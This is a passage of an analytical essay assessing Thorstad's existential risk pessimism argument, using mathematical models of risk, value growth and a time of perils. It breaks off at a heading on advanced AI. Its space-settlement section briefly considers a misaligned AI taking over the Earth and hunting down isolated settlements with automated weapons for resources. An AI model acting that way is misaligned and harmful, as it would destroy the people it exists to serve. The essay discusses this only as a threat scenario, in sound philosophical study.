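# Does rising future value answer Thorstad's existential risk pessimism argument?

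## Thorstad's argument and the model behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Many philosophers think that lowering such risks even slightly would do more good than almost anything else, because so many future lives depend on it. Many of them also think the risks are high. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

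In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argued that these two beliefs mostly work against each other. They seem to support each other because people usually see a stronger case for acting on a threat when it is more likely. Thorstad calls the view that existential risk is very high *existential risk pessimism*, and sets the risk at 20% for illustration. The *astronomical value thesis* is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He finds that, across a range of models, pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk enough to put the thesis in doubt. He doesn't specify how large a value must be to count as astronomical, but he has in mind a comparison with work on problems such as poverty and global health. Defenders of the thesis think existential risk reduction is enormously more valuable than such work.

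Thorstad reaches this result while granting his opponents both expected value and totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter when the people who enjoy it live. The result comes from arithmetic about how much future there is likely to be.

### Where the model comes from

The arithmetic comes from *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014), which circulated only as a draft. In it, Ord described a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and asked what further assumptions would make it truly vast. Tom Adamczewski, then an undergraduate, worked from this draft in *The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski 2017), where he set out the equations at greater length and added his own extensions. A manuscript of the same paper carries the name Thomas M. Sittler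 (2018). Ord published a shorter version of the model as appendix E of *The Precipice*.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad (2022) credited the model to both Ord and Adamczewski. Adamczewski publicly declined his share of the credit, and the 2023 article names Ord alone. Ord is one of the best-known existential risk pessimists, although the model poses a problem for pessimists.

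Ord wanted this model to replace an informal argument he called the trivial model. Let A be the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R the total risk of failing to. The future is then worth (1 − R)A, and since A is immense, even a tiny reduction in R is worth an immense amount. Adamczewski points out that R here is the total risk over all time, which nobody knows how to estimate, and that it is easily mistaken for the risk in this century. Anyone who makes that mistake is assuming that there is no risk after this century.

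### The Simple Model

Thorstad's name for Ord's model is the Simple Model. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- Every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r.
- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

A century's value counts only if humanity survives to the end of that century. The chance of surviving the first is 1 − r, of surviving the first two (1 − r)², and so on. Write V[W] for the expected value of the world's future:

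V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This is a geometric series whose terms shrink quickly when r is large. When r is 20%, humanity's whole future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries, compared with 999v when r is 0.1%.

Now take an action X that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. With r at 20% and f at 10%, risk this century falls to 18% and the chance of surviving it rises from 80% to 82%. Every term in the series contains that first survival probability exactly once, so every term grows in the proportion 82 to 80, and the total goes from 4v to 4.1v. The action is worth 0.1v. In general, with V[X] for the value the action adds:

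V[X] = fv

The risk r does not appear in the result, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Two effects cancel: halving a large risk raises the probability of survival more than halving a small one, but a world with large risks has proportionally less future to gain. Adamczewski quotes Ord's comment that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

The model also caps the value of reducing risk. Since f cannot exceed 1, even eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth only v. How modest an action's value is depends on how much it reduces the risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, or ten years of everyone's lives, which is a great deal by any ordinary standard. But Thorstad has in mind interventions with a very small chance of making the difference, and his example cuts the risk by a trillionth. With about eight billion people alive,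 a century contains something like 800 billion years of life, so a trillionth of it is less than one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

### Absolute cuts, and cuts in every century

It might seem unfair to measure the action by the fraction of risk it removes, since taking risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than taking it from 2% to 1%, though both halve it. Suppose instead that the action lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points, from r to r − f. Its value in the Simple Model is then fv/r, so a higher starting risk now lowers the action's value, whereas before it made no difference. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, because at the lower risk survivors can expect a future ten times as long. The value still cannot exceed v, since the action cannot remove more risk than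 there is.

We need evidence to decide which measure suits real interventions, but reducing risk does not have astronomical value for the pessimist on either one. Ord preferred fractions because he expected each percentage point of risk to become harder to remove as fewer remain. Halving this century's risk adds half a century of expected civilisation, and he thought this modest gain roughly matched the size of the task, since people might have to give up new technologies or live under much heavier surveillance to achieve it.

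An action with lasting effects is worth more, but cutting risk by 10% in *every* century, from 20% to 18%, is still worth only 5v/9.

### The general identity

The step in which every term grew in the same proportion did not depend on the centuries being equally valuable, or on later risks matching this one. It needed only that the action change this century's survival probability and nothing else. That probability rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, so the value of the whole future rises in the same ratio, and the gain is

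V[X] = V[W] × fr/(1 − r)

Thorstad credits this form to the mathematician David Holmes, and *High risk, low reward* relies on it in an appendix.

A small rearrangement makes it easier to read. Let K be the expected value of the future given that humanity survives the present century, counting the present century itself. Then V[W] is (1 − r)K, and

V[X] = f × r × K

The value of an action is the survival probability it adds, fr, multiplied by the value of survival, K. In the Simple Model, K is v/r, so r cancels and the action is worth fv.

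In this form of the formula, pessimism has two opposite effects on the value of the action. High risk this century makes r large, which raises the value, while high risk in later centuries makes K small, which lowers it. The Simple Model uses one letter for both risks, so the two effects always cancel in that model. The table treats the two risks separately and gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, with v held constant.

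| Risk this century | Every later century at 20% | Every later century at 2% | Every later century at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 1v | 10v |
| 2% | 0.01v | 0.1v | 1v |
| 0.2% | 0.001v | 0.01v | 0.1v |

The Simple Model is the diagonal, where every entry is 0.1v. Greater optimism about the present century (moving down a column) makes the action less valuable, while greater optimism about later centuries (moving along a row) makes it more valuable. With f and r fixed, the dispute over the astronomical value thesis is entirely about how large K is.

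### "This century" and "per century"

That distinction matters because the estimates Thorstad cites for pessimism all cover a single period. Ord's one in six is for the hundred years after 2020. It is not a claim that humanity, if it survives, will face the same risk in the thirtieth century. Readers of the 2022 paper complained that Thorstad seemed to attribute to Ord and others a view they had never stated.

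The evidence supports the complaint. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about his book, Ord said that a period as dangerous as this one could last only "a handful of centuries". He thought that either the risk would destroy humanity or humanity would reduce it. This view is pessimistic about the present but somewhat hopeful about what comes after, so it belongs in the top row of the table, well to the right of the first column.

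Thorstad's papers define pessimism as a view about risk *this century*, while his blog post *High Risk, Low Reward* defines it as a claim about *per-century* risk. He has conceded that his wording is misleading. He explained that the natural fix was to define pessimism as a claim about the present century, and that an early draft did so, but he then had to keep repeating that the models also assumed constant risk, which readers found clumsy.

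Thorstad suggests in his blog post that many people in these debates have been arguing for the other side, since showing that risk is low strengthens the case for reducing it. His concession limits that point. It holds for someone who shows that risk is low in every century and who either measures the action in percentage points or expects later centuries to be worth more. It fails for someone who shows only that *this* century is safer than people fear. If later risk is 0.2% a century, learning that the present risk is 2% rather than 20% reduces the value of a 10% relative cut from 10v to 1v.

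The core of the argument still holds, however, because a one-in-six risk this century does not make K large. A pessimist who wants to claim astronomical value still needs a reason to think that the future beyond this century is long, rich, or both, and estimates of the present danger don't provide one. Thorstad has said that his paper can be read as advice to pessimists that they should probably believe in a time of perils, a limited period of high risk followed by safety.

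### The value-growth reply

Another way to make K large is to drop the assumption that every century is worth the same. Thorstad calls the model's assumptions restrictive, and he accepts that on many views about the value of populations, later centuries will probably be worth more than this one, since they may hold more people who live longer and better lives. Adamczewski cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could contain 10²³ human beings. A defender of the astronomical value thesis can therefore accept the identity and high risk in every century, and still object that v is the wrong unit, because the Simple Model values survival at a handful of centuries like the present one, while survival gives humanity a chance at centuries worth millions or billions of times as much. But value has to grow fast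 enough to offset the shrinking chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it. At 20% risk a century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the next fifty centuries, so the fiftieth would have to be worth 70,000 times the present one to add one v to the expected value of the future.

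## Value growth while risk stays constant

The simplest way to model growth is to let value rise in a straight line, so that the tenth century is worth 10v if humanity survives it. Ord and Adamczewski considered nothing faster. *High risk, low reward* also covers quadratic growth, in which century i is worth i²v, and an appendix adds cubic growth, in which it is worth i³v. Risk stays at r in every century. The identity V[X] = f × r × K still applies, so the new task is to work out K, which in the linear case is v + 2v(1 − r) + 3v(1 − r)² + …, and in the other cases is the same sum with squares or cubes. Multiplying by fr gives:

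- Linear growth: V[X] = fv/r
- Quadratic growth: V[X] = fv(2 − r)/r²
- Cubic growth: V[X] = fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³

For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the formulas give these values:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Simple Model) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
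| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Thorstad concludes that growth helps the pessimist only modestly. At 20% risk per century, even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only 5v under linear growth and 45v under quadratic growth. Under quadratic growth, the hundredth century is worth 10,000v, but the chance of surviving that long is about one in five billion, so it adds almost nothing to the expected value. The ninth century adds the most.

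Pessimism about risk also lowers the value of the action more when growth is faster. Raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% divides that value by 100 under linear growth, by about 11,000 under quadratic growth and by more than a million under cubic growth. With fast growth, most of the value lies in late centuries, which the world is unlikely to reach unless risk is low.

This comparison between a pessimist and an optimist counts against the idea that pessimism *supports* the astronomical value thesis, but it doesn't show that a pessimist must reject the thesis. The pessimist's figure, in the first column, rises with each step to faster growth. If growth were fast enough, her figure could be a millionth of the optimist's and still be astronomical.

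### From cubic to quintic growth

Thorstad posted a version of his working paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. That version considered growth rates only up to quadratic, and a commenter asked about cubic growth. If humanity settles space in every direction at a steady speed, the settled region is a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. But the commenter added that settlers might permanently use up the interior's resources, so that only the region near the frontier still produced value. Because a sphere's surface area grows with the square of its radius, growth in value would then be roughly quadratic again.

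Thorstad replied that cubic growth is a strong assumption, which many economists would refuse to take seriously in a paper. It makes a century worth 8,000v twenty centuries from now and a million v a hundred centuries from now. He also argued that cubic growth isn't enough. At 20% risk, a 10% cut is worth one fortieth of V[W], the value of the whole future. Cubic growth puts V[W] at 2,420v, so the cut is worth 60.5v, as the table shows. The cut is worth about 1,085v with quartic growth, which uses the fourth power of i, and about 24,000v with quintic growth. Thorstad granted that growth has some effect, but thought it took a surprising amount of growth to do what a lower estimate of risk would do more easily.

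It is less clear that 24,000v falls short of astronomical value. Thorstad sets no threshold, but he accepts that quadratic growth can lead to astronomical value once risk is low. The pessimist's 24,000v lies between the values in the quadratic row for 2% risk (495v) and 0.2% risk (49,950v).

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) quotes Bostrom as saying that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, even on conservative assumptions. Thorstad objects that Bostrom must mean cumulative risk over the whole future, which present people can barely affect. But we can still ask how much growth it would take for the same cut in this century's risk alone to be worth that much. Suppose a century contains 800 billion years of life, and a life lasts a hundred years, as Bostrom assumes. Starting from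 20% risk, the cut is then worth about 400 lives in the Simple Model, 240,000 under cubic growth and 97 million under quintic growth. Quintic growth therefore almost matches Bostrom's figure, while cubic growth falls short by a factor of about 400. Thorstad's reply works against cubic growth, but his quintic figure is large enough to help defenders of the thesis, such as Bostrom.

### Will value grow?

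The pessimist still needs a reason to expect growth like this, and Thorstad has several doubts about it, the first concerning population. Under totalism, a century's value depends heavily on how many people live in it, and that number may soon be falling. *Three mistakes* reports that global fertility has dropped from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and that demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing ever threatens humanity's survival.

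At ten billion lives a century, that is two or three centuries of people. K would then be at most about 3v, and a 10% cut in a 20% risk would be worth at most about 0.06v, which is less than under the Simple Model.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden make a related argument, using standard models of population dynamics to challenge the view that preventing extinction should be the top priority for people who care equally about all generations. The final version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2025), appeared in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Alexandrie lists as its first takeaway that the usual argument from the loss of all future generations relies on an assumption about the global population. Thorstad infers from their work that wars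 and famines in the coming decades might change the number of future lives by an amount within a factor of ten to a hundred of what extinction would.

These projections also extrapolate centuries beyond any data. Thorstad answers two reasons for expecting the decline to reverse. High-fertility groups might come to make up most of humanity, but fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Technology might make children easier to raise, but washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. He allows that the projections could be wrong, and adds that someone who rejects them need not assume that humanity will fill every habitable place. That seems fair, but he sets digital minds aside, partly because their numbers might change in quite different ways. Fertility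 trends are therefore much better evidence about a biological human future than about all the futures the value-growth reply could appeal to.

The second doubt is about when the cubic growth starts. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models a future in which humanity keeps settling other stars indefinitely. As Thorstad describes the model, settlement begins only after a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with each settled star adding 5% of the value of present life on Earth. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life for certain, and the other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The second has the higher expected value only if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% a century.

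Thorstad thinks even this expansion is too fast. New colonists would have plenty of land and resources, so they would have little reason to leave until their planet became crowded. If a colony takes a thousand years to mature and the next star is five light-years away, the frontier advances at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold then falls to about 0.145% a century. If risk is 1.34% a century, the old threshold, the short-term project is five hundred times as valuable as the long-term one.

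Both thresholds are far below 20%, so a pessimist who expects constant risk gets very little help from Tarsney's model. Much of the reason is that growth starts late. If value stays at v for ten centuries and only then starts to grow cubically, the value of a 10% cut at 20% risk falls from 60.5v to about 6.6v. But the model leaves out any growth on Earth or in the solar system during the first thousand years, which is the period a pessimist should care about most.

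Thorstad's third doubt is that well-being may not grow as fast as wealth. He writes that Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is, but it doesn't follow that Musk's life goes a million times better. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics, then exponential growth in income produces only linear growth in well-being, and the pessimist's figure in the linear row of the table is half a century. Very fast growth in value would then have to come mainly from population growth. Economic growth used to increase the population, when food and other resources limited how many children people could raise, but it no longer does so in rich countries and may never do so again.

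### Exponential growth

Suppose nevertheless that value multiplies by the same factor, a, every century, so that century i is worth aⁱv. The expected value of the future is then

V[W] = v[a(1 − r) + a²(1 − r)² + a³(1 − r)³ + …]

Each term is a(1 − r) times the one before. If a is at least 1/(1 − r), the terms never shrink and the sum is infinite. Otherwise the action is worth

V[X] = frav/(1 − a(1 − r))

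At 20% risk the threshold for a is 1.25. Growth of 25% a century is enough, and that is only about 0.22% a year.

The appendix to *High risk, low reward* tabulates values for this model, and every entry in the 20% risk column is finite and small, with a maximum of 0.6v. But the fastest growth in the table is 20% a century, just below the rate at which the pessimist's sum becomes infinite. Thorstad calls this "20% annual value growth", which must be a slip, since the formula applies the growth factor once per century. Growth of 20% a century is less than 0.2% a year. On the same page, Thorstad cites a forecast that income per head will grow by 2.1% a year this century, which compounds to roughly eightfold growth. With a = 8, the terms in the sum grow by a factor of 6.4 each century, even after allowing for the 20% risk. So the table leaves out growth at anything like the current economic rate.

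He also leaves it out because nobody should expect exponential growth to continue forever. The past few centuries of exponential growth are an exception in a very long history of slower growth. At 2.1% a year, today's average income of about $12,000 would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 11,000 years. *This can go on pt 1 the simmer scenario* quotes a similar calculation by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term future. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

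This is a good reason to reject the infinite sum, but not to think that growth must be slow in the next thousand years, which get most of the weight at 20% risk. The 25% threshold also matters for temporary growth, because each century adds more to the sum than the one before it as long as value grows by more than 25% a century. Cubic growth stays above that rate up to the thirteenth century and then falls below it. Cubic growth and steady 2.1% annual growth both make the second century worth 8v, but the third century is worth only 27v under cubic growth, compared with 64v under exponential growth.

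### Fast growth up to a ceiling

Another commenter on the 2022 post avoided the objection to endless growth by proposing that value follows a logistic curve, rising very quickly at first and then levelling off near a physical limit. He expected a civilisation seeking resources to expand rapidly until it had nowhere else to go. Judging by how little of the sun's energy humanity uses, he thought a century could eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered logistic growth and invited the commenter to work it out. The 2023 article added the cubic and exponential models, but none in which value levels off.

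The main effect of a ceiling is easy to calculate. Suppose that after n centuries, value reaches B times v and stays there. The centuries on that plateau contribute

f × B × (1 − r)ⁿ × v

to the value of the action. This is the Simple Model's fv, multiplied by the height of the plateau and by the chance of surviving long enough to reach it.

Here is an example, with illustrative numbers that come from neither Thorstad nor the commenter. Century i is worth 8ⁱv for ten centuries, which corresponds to about 2.1% growth a year. After that, value stays level at 8¹⁰v, or just over a billion v. Risk is 20% in every century and never falls. Humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving the first ten centuries, so the plateau contributes 0.1 × 1.07 billion × 0.107, or about 11.5 million v. The ten centuries of growth contribute another 3.4 million v. A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth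 about 15 million v. (Like Thorstad's exponential model, this one applies a full century of growth to the present century. Starting at v instead gives about 1.9 million v.)

By Bostrom's measure, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of one percentage point would now be worth about 60 billion lives, 600 times his figure. Capped growth of this kind can support the astronomical value thesis even if risk stays constant.

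Some of the numbers in *Three mistakes* support the same conclusion. Thorstad takes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives a century, a billion times their figure for Earth. Over the whole period they consider, this comes to 10²⁷ lives. Adding a constant 20% risk per century reduces the expected number to 4 × 10¹⁹, which is still a billion times as many as the same risk leaves on Earth. A 10% reduction in this century's risk would add about 10¹⁸ lives. Thorstad points out that the calculation favors longtermists by assuming that the solar system is full from the start. He objects that it is based on how many people the solar system *could* hold rather than how many are likely to live there.

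That objection applies to the example too. Ten centuries of economic growth at the current rate would not make a century a billion times as valuable unless the number of people, or of other minds whose lives matter, also grew enormously. The benefit of the 10% cut depends heavily on how fast value grows and when that growth begins. If value only doubled each century for ten centuries before levelling off, the cut would be worth about 18v. The next table keeps the original eightfold growth and the 20% risk, but holds value at v for a time before growth begins.

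| Delay before growth begins | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| None | 15 million v |
| 20 centuries | 172,000v |
| 50 centuries | 213v |
| 100 centuries | 0.1v |

If the billionfold rise is delayed by a hundred centuries, it is worth almost nothing to the pessimist, and the result is close to that of the Simple Model. At a constant 20% risk, value growth can rescue the astronomical value thesis only if enough of it happens in the first few dozen centuries.

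## Value growth when risk later falls: the time of perils

Growth in value has much less risk to offset if the risk later falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations inventing the means to destroy themselves. Some learn to control those means and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. *High risk, low reward* treats the hypothesis that humanity is living through such a period as the best way to reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis.

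### Thorstad's formula

Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, rₗ. Every century is still worth v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V[SAFE]

where V[SAFE] = v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ is the Simple Model's value for a world that starts at the lower risk. The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which can never exceed v. Thorstad calls the second term the crucial factor. It multiplies the survival probability that the action adds, fr, by the chance of getting through the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe world beyond them.

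If r is 20%, the perilous period lasts two centuries and the post-peril risk is 0.1%, a 10% cut in risk is worth 16v, or 160 times its value in the Simple Model. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4v, because humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving that long. If the period lasts two centuries but the post-peril risk is 1%, the cut is worth 1.6v.

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and can expect a long and happy life afterwards, so it makes sense for her to spend a great deal on surviving. The other faces it for a year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

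### Adding growth

Thorstad grants that in the two-century case, once value growth is included, the action "may well have astronomical value", but he doesn't calculate how much. The figures below, which are not his, combine his growth paths with his time of perils, using the identity V[X] = f × r × K. They show the value of a 10% cut in risk when risk is 20% during the perilous period and 0.1% a century afterwards.

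| Growth in value | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | Risk never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 16,000v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.9v | 0.5v |
| Quadratic | 32 million v | 5.4 million v | 590,000v | 750v | 4.5v |
| Cubic | 96 billion v | 16 billion v | 1.8 billion v | 2.2 million v | 60.5v |

Value growth and falling risk amplify each other. With two perilous centuries, falling risk alone multiplies the value of the action by 160, cubic growth alone multiplies it by 605, and the two together multiply it by almost a trillion. This is because growth takes time to produce large values, and low risk makes the world more likely to survive that long. Making the post-peril risk ten times smaller makes the safe world about ten times as valuable without growth, but about ten thousand times as valuable with cubic growth.

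Thorstad writes that as the perilous period approaches fifty centuries, or the post-peril risk approaches 1%, it becomes very hard to see how further changes to the model could give the action very high value. With fifty perilous centuries, this holds for linear growth, but cubic growth still gives 2.2 million v. With two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 1%, cubic growth gives about 9.6 million v. His conditions are strict mainly because his table holds value constant.

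The cubic figures assume that growth continues for an extremely long time. At a post-peril risk of 0.1%, the century that adds the most expected value is roughly the three-thousandth, 300,000 years from now. But the 10% cut in risk can also be enormously valuable when growth stops early. In the earlier example, value rises eightfold each century for ten centuries and then levels off at about a billion v. The cut was worth 15 million v at a constant 20% risk, but it is worth about 17 billion v if risk falls to 0.1% after two perilous centuries.

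Delay also matters much less when risk later falls. Postponing that growth by a hundred centuries reduces the value of the cut to about 15 billion v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. So if risk falls soon, the pessimist can largely ignore Thorstad's doubts about when growth will begin, but not his doubts about whether it will happen at all.

### When pessimism raises the value

A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 post noticed that pessimism can make the action more valuable if the perilous period is short. If r is the risk per century and N is the length of the period in centuries, the crucial factor depends on r through r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. A small increase in r therefore raises the crucial factor whenever N is below 1/r, which means fewer than five centuries when r is 20% and fewer than six at Ord's estimate of one in six.

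If two perilous centuries are followed by centuries with 0.1% risk each, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about 2v when the perilous risk is 2% per century, and 16v when it is 20%. The cut is worth more on the pessimist's estimate because it removes two percentage points of risk instead of 0.2, and only one more perilous century comes before the safe period. The same reasoning applies if value grows, because the value of the safe period doesn't depend on the risk in the perilous centuries.

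This fails if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one point of risk adds one point to the chance of surviving this century whatever r is, so a higher r only makes the other perilous centuries harder to survive. In the same example, removing one point is worth about 9.8v at 2% risk and 8v at 20%, so pessimism slightly lowers the action's value.

### A model in yearly steps

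In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Arvo Muñoz Morán extended the model to many more combinations of value growth and risk. He measured time in years instead of centuries and let the effects of an action last from one year to 2,000. Value could stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve. Risk could stay constant, drop after one perilous period, drop and then rise again for a second perilous period, or decay exponentially.

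The table gives some of his results for an action that cuts risk by 0.01% of its level for a single year. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.067 | 36 |
| One perilous period | 0.0018 | 10,900 | 1,720 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0015 | 8,820 | 1,400 |

Cubic growth multiplies the value of the action by nearly 700 under constant risk and by about six million under a time of perils. The report's text gives 11 million for the second figure, but its table implies the lower number. Logistic growth increases the value more than cubic growth when risk is constant, because it comes early, while people are still likely to be alive, but cubic growth increases it more when risk falls, because it continues indefinitely.

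A second perilous period reduces the value by only 17% to 19% in these three cases, which is roughly what one would expect if there is about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies in the second period. A pessimist can therefore accept that dangers will return once or twice, though an endless series of such periods would bring back something close to constant risk.

Under a time of perils, an action that reduces risk for fifty years is worth about fifty times as much as one that reduces it for a year, but extending the effect from fifty years to 2,000 makes the action less than four times as valuable. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions reduce risk for longer than fifty years. He also warns that there is very little data to fit such a model to, so the exact figures are less reliable than the comparisons between them.

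### Why would risk fall?

Pessimists think risk is high because humanity has developed technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk seems likely to rise. A fall from 20% to 0.1% a century is a two-hundredfold drop, and the pessimist has to explain what would cause it.

One explanation for why risk would later fall is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity, even if the average person doesn't change much. Thorstad replies that neither says much about why humanity would become wiser soon or how that would reduce risk so sharply.

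He considers two of the virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would care about everyone's survival, whereas a nation cares mainly about its own citizens. This difference is limited, because China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people. Even for a country with only 5%, uniting with all the others would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to decision-makers. As for patience, citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have had some effect on climate policy, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

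The factor of twenty limits only how much more decision-makers would care, so risk could fall by more than that. The calculation also leaves out that countries would have less reason to build dangerous weapons if they no longer feared each other. Even so, hoping for wisdom is a weak argument until someone describes how it would produce a drop of this size.

### Richer societies and safety

In *Existential risk and growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed a more specific mechanism. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. In his model, one part of the economy produces consumption goods, which raise risk, and another produces safety, which lowers it. With moderate parameters, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed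 one for pollution.

Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils. His main objection is that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas pessimists worry mostly about technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. Safety research can be dangerous too. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Thorstad also doubts that societies will divide their resources as well as the model assumes, since every country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

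A later model answers the main objection. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology itself raise the risk. The probability of catastrophe per year is

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that society allows itself, and δ̄, α and β are positive constants. Society lowers x when it sacrifices consumption for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes or monitoring for pandemics. While people are poor, the best policy is to sacrifice nothing, so risk rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the best policy is to lower x, and x can fall fast enough to reduce risk even though technology keeps getting more dangerous.

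In their simulation, risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. The decline is slower than in Thorstad's model. Risk eventually halves about every 170 years, so it takes more than a thousand years to fall from its peak to 0.1% a century. The planner who chooses the policy discounts the future at 2% a year, so the result doesn't require the extraordinary patience that Thorstad thinks voters would reject.

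Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this version is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. They seem to be right about what causes the risk. But the model requires β to be greater than α, so society could always make itself safer by devoting all the gains from new technology to safety. The asteroid example gives reason to doubt that this holds for every danger. The model also still assumes optimal policy, and they accept that serious policy failures could weaken or reverse their conclusions about growth. In the abstract of a newer version, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

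Wealth might therefore drive both growth in value and the fall in risk, but this model limits how far it can do both. Long-term survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough (γ > 1 in the model). In that case, well-being has a ceiling, which is only about 50% above today's level with the simulation's parameters. If well-being instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, there is no ceiling, but people keep accepting too much risk in exchange for more consumption, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. So if wealth makes the future safe, most of the growth in value has to come from a larger population.

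### Space settlement

Settling other planets could increase the population, and it might also make humanity harder to destroy, since a disaster on one planet would leave the others intact. Thorstad agrees that this would protect against natural risks such as asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next hundred years at one in ten thousand and total existential risk at one in six. Pessimists mainly worry about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth, and he thinks people who could infect everyone on Earth could probably get the pathogen to another planet. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

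In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replied that not every settlement has to be safe. Distance would make wars between planets difficult and mostly pointless. A hostile AI or a harmful ideology could spread by radio, but only to people who were listening, and some groups would leave Earth to cut themselves off. If there were enough settlements, a minority that survived in isolation could give humanity a long future.

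Commenters on his post objected that an AI wouldn't need anyone to listen, since sending an automated weapon across space is much easier than sending a colony. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlements, and that the settlers might see the attack coming. One commenter replied that whatever would lead an AI to kill isolated islanders on Earth, such as a need for all available resources, would also lead it to Pluto. The disagreement then seems to be about what such an AI would want, and settlements within the solar system look like weak protection against the risk that pessimists fear most.

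Interstellar settlement is more promising, and its slowness matters less if value is growing. With a perilous period of twenty centuries, the 10% cut is worth 0.4v without growth but 1.8 billion v with cubic growth. Expansion through space is also the usual reason for expecting cubic growth. If settlement brings both more people and more safety, the futures in which value grows fastest are also more likely to be the ones in which risk falls. But if settlement took fifty or a hundred centuries at 20% risk, humanity would still have almost no chance of surviving to achieve it.

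### Advanced AI

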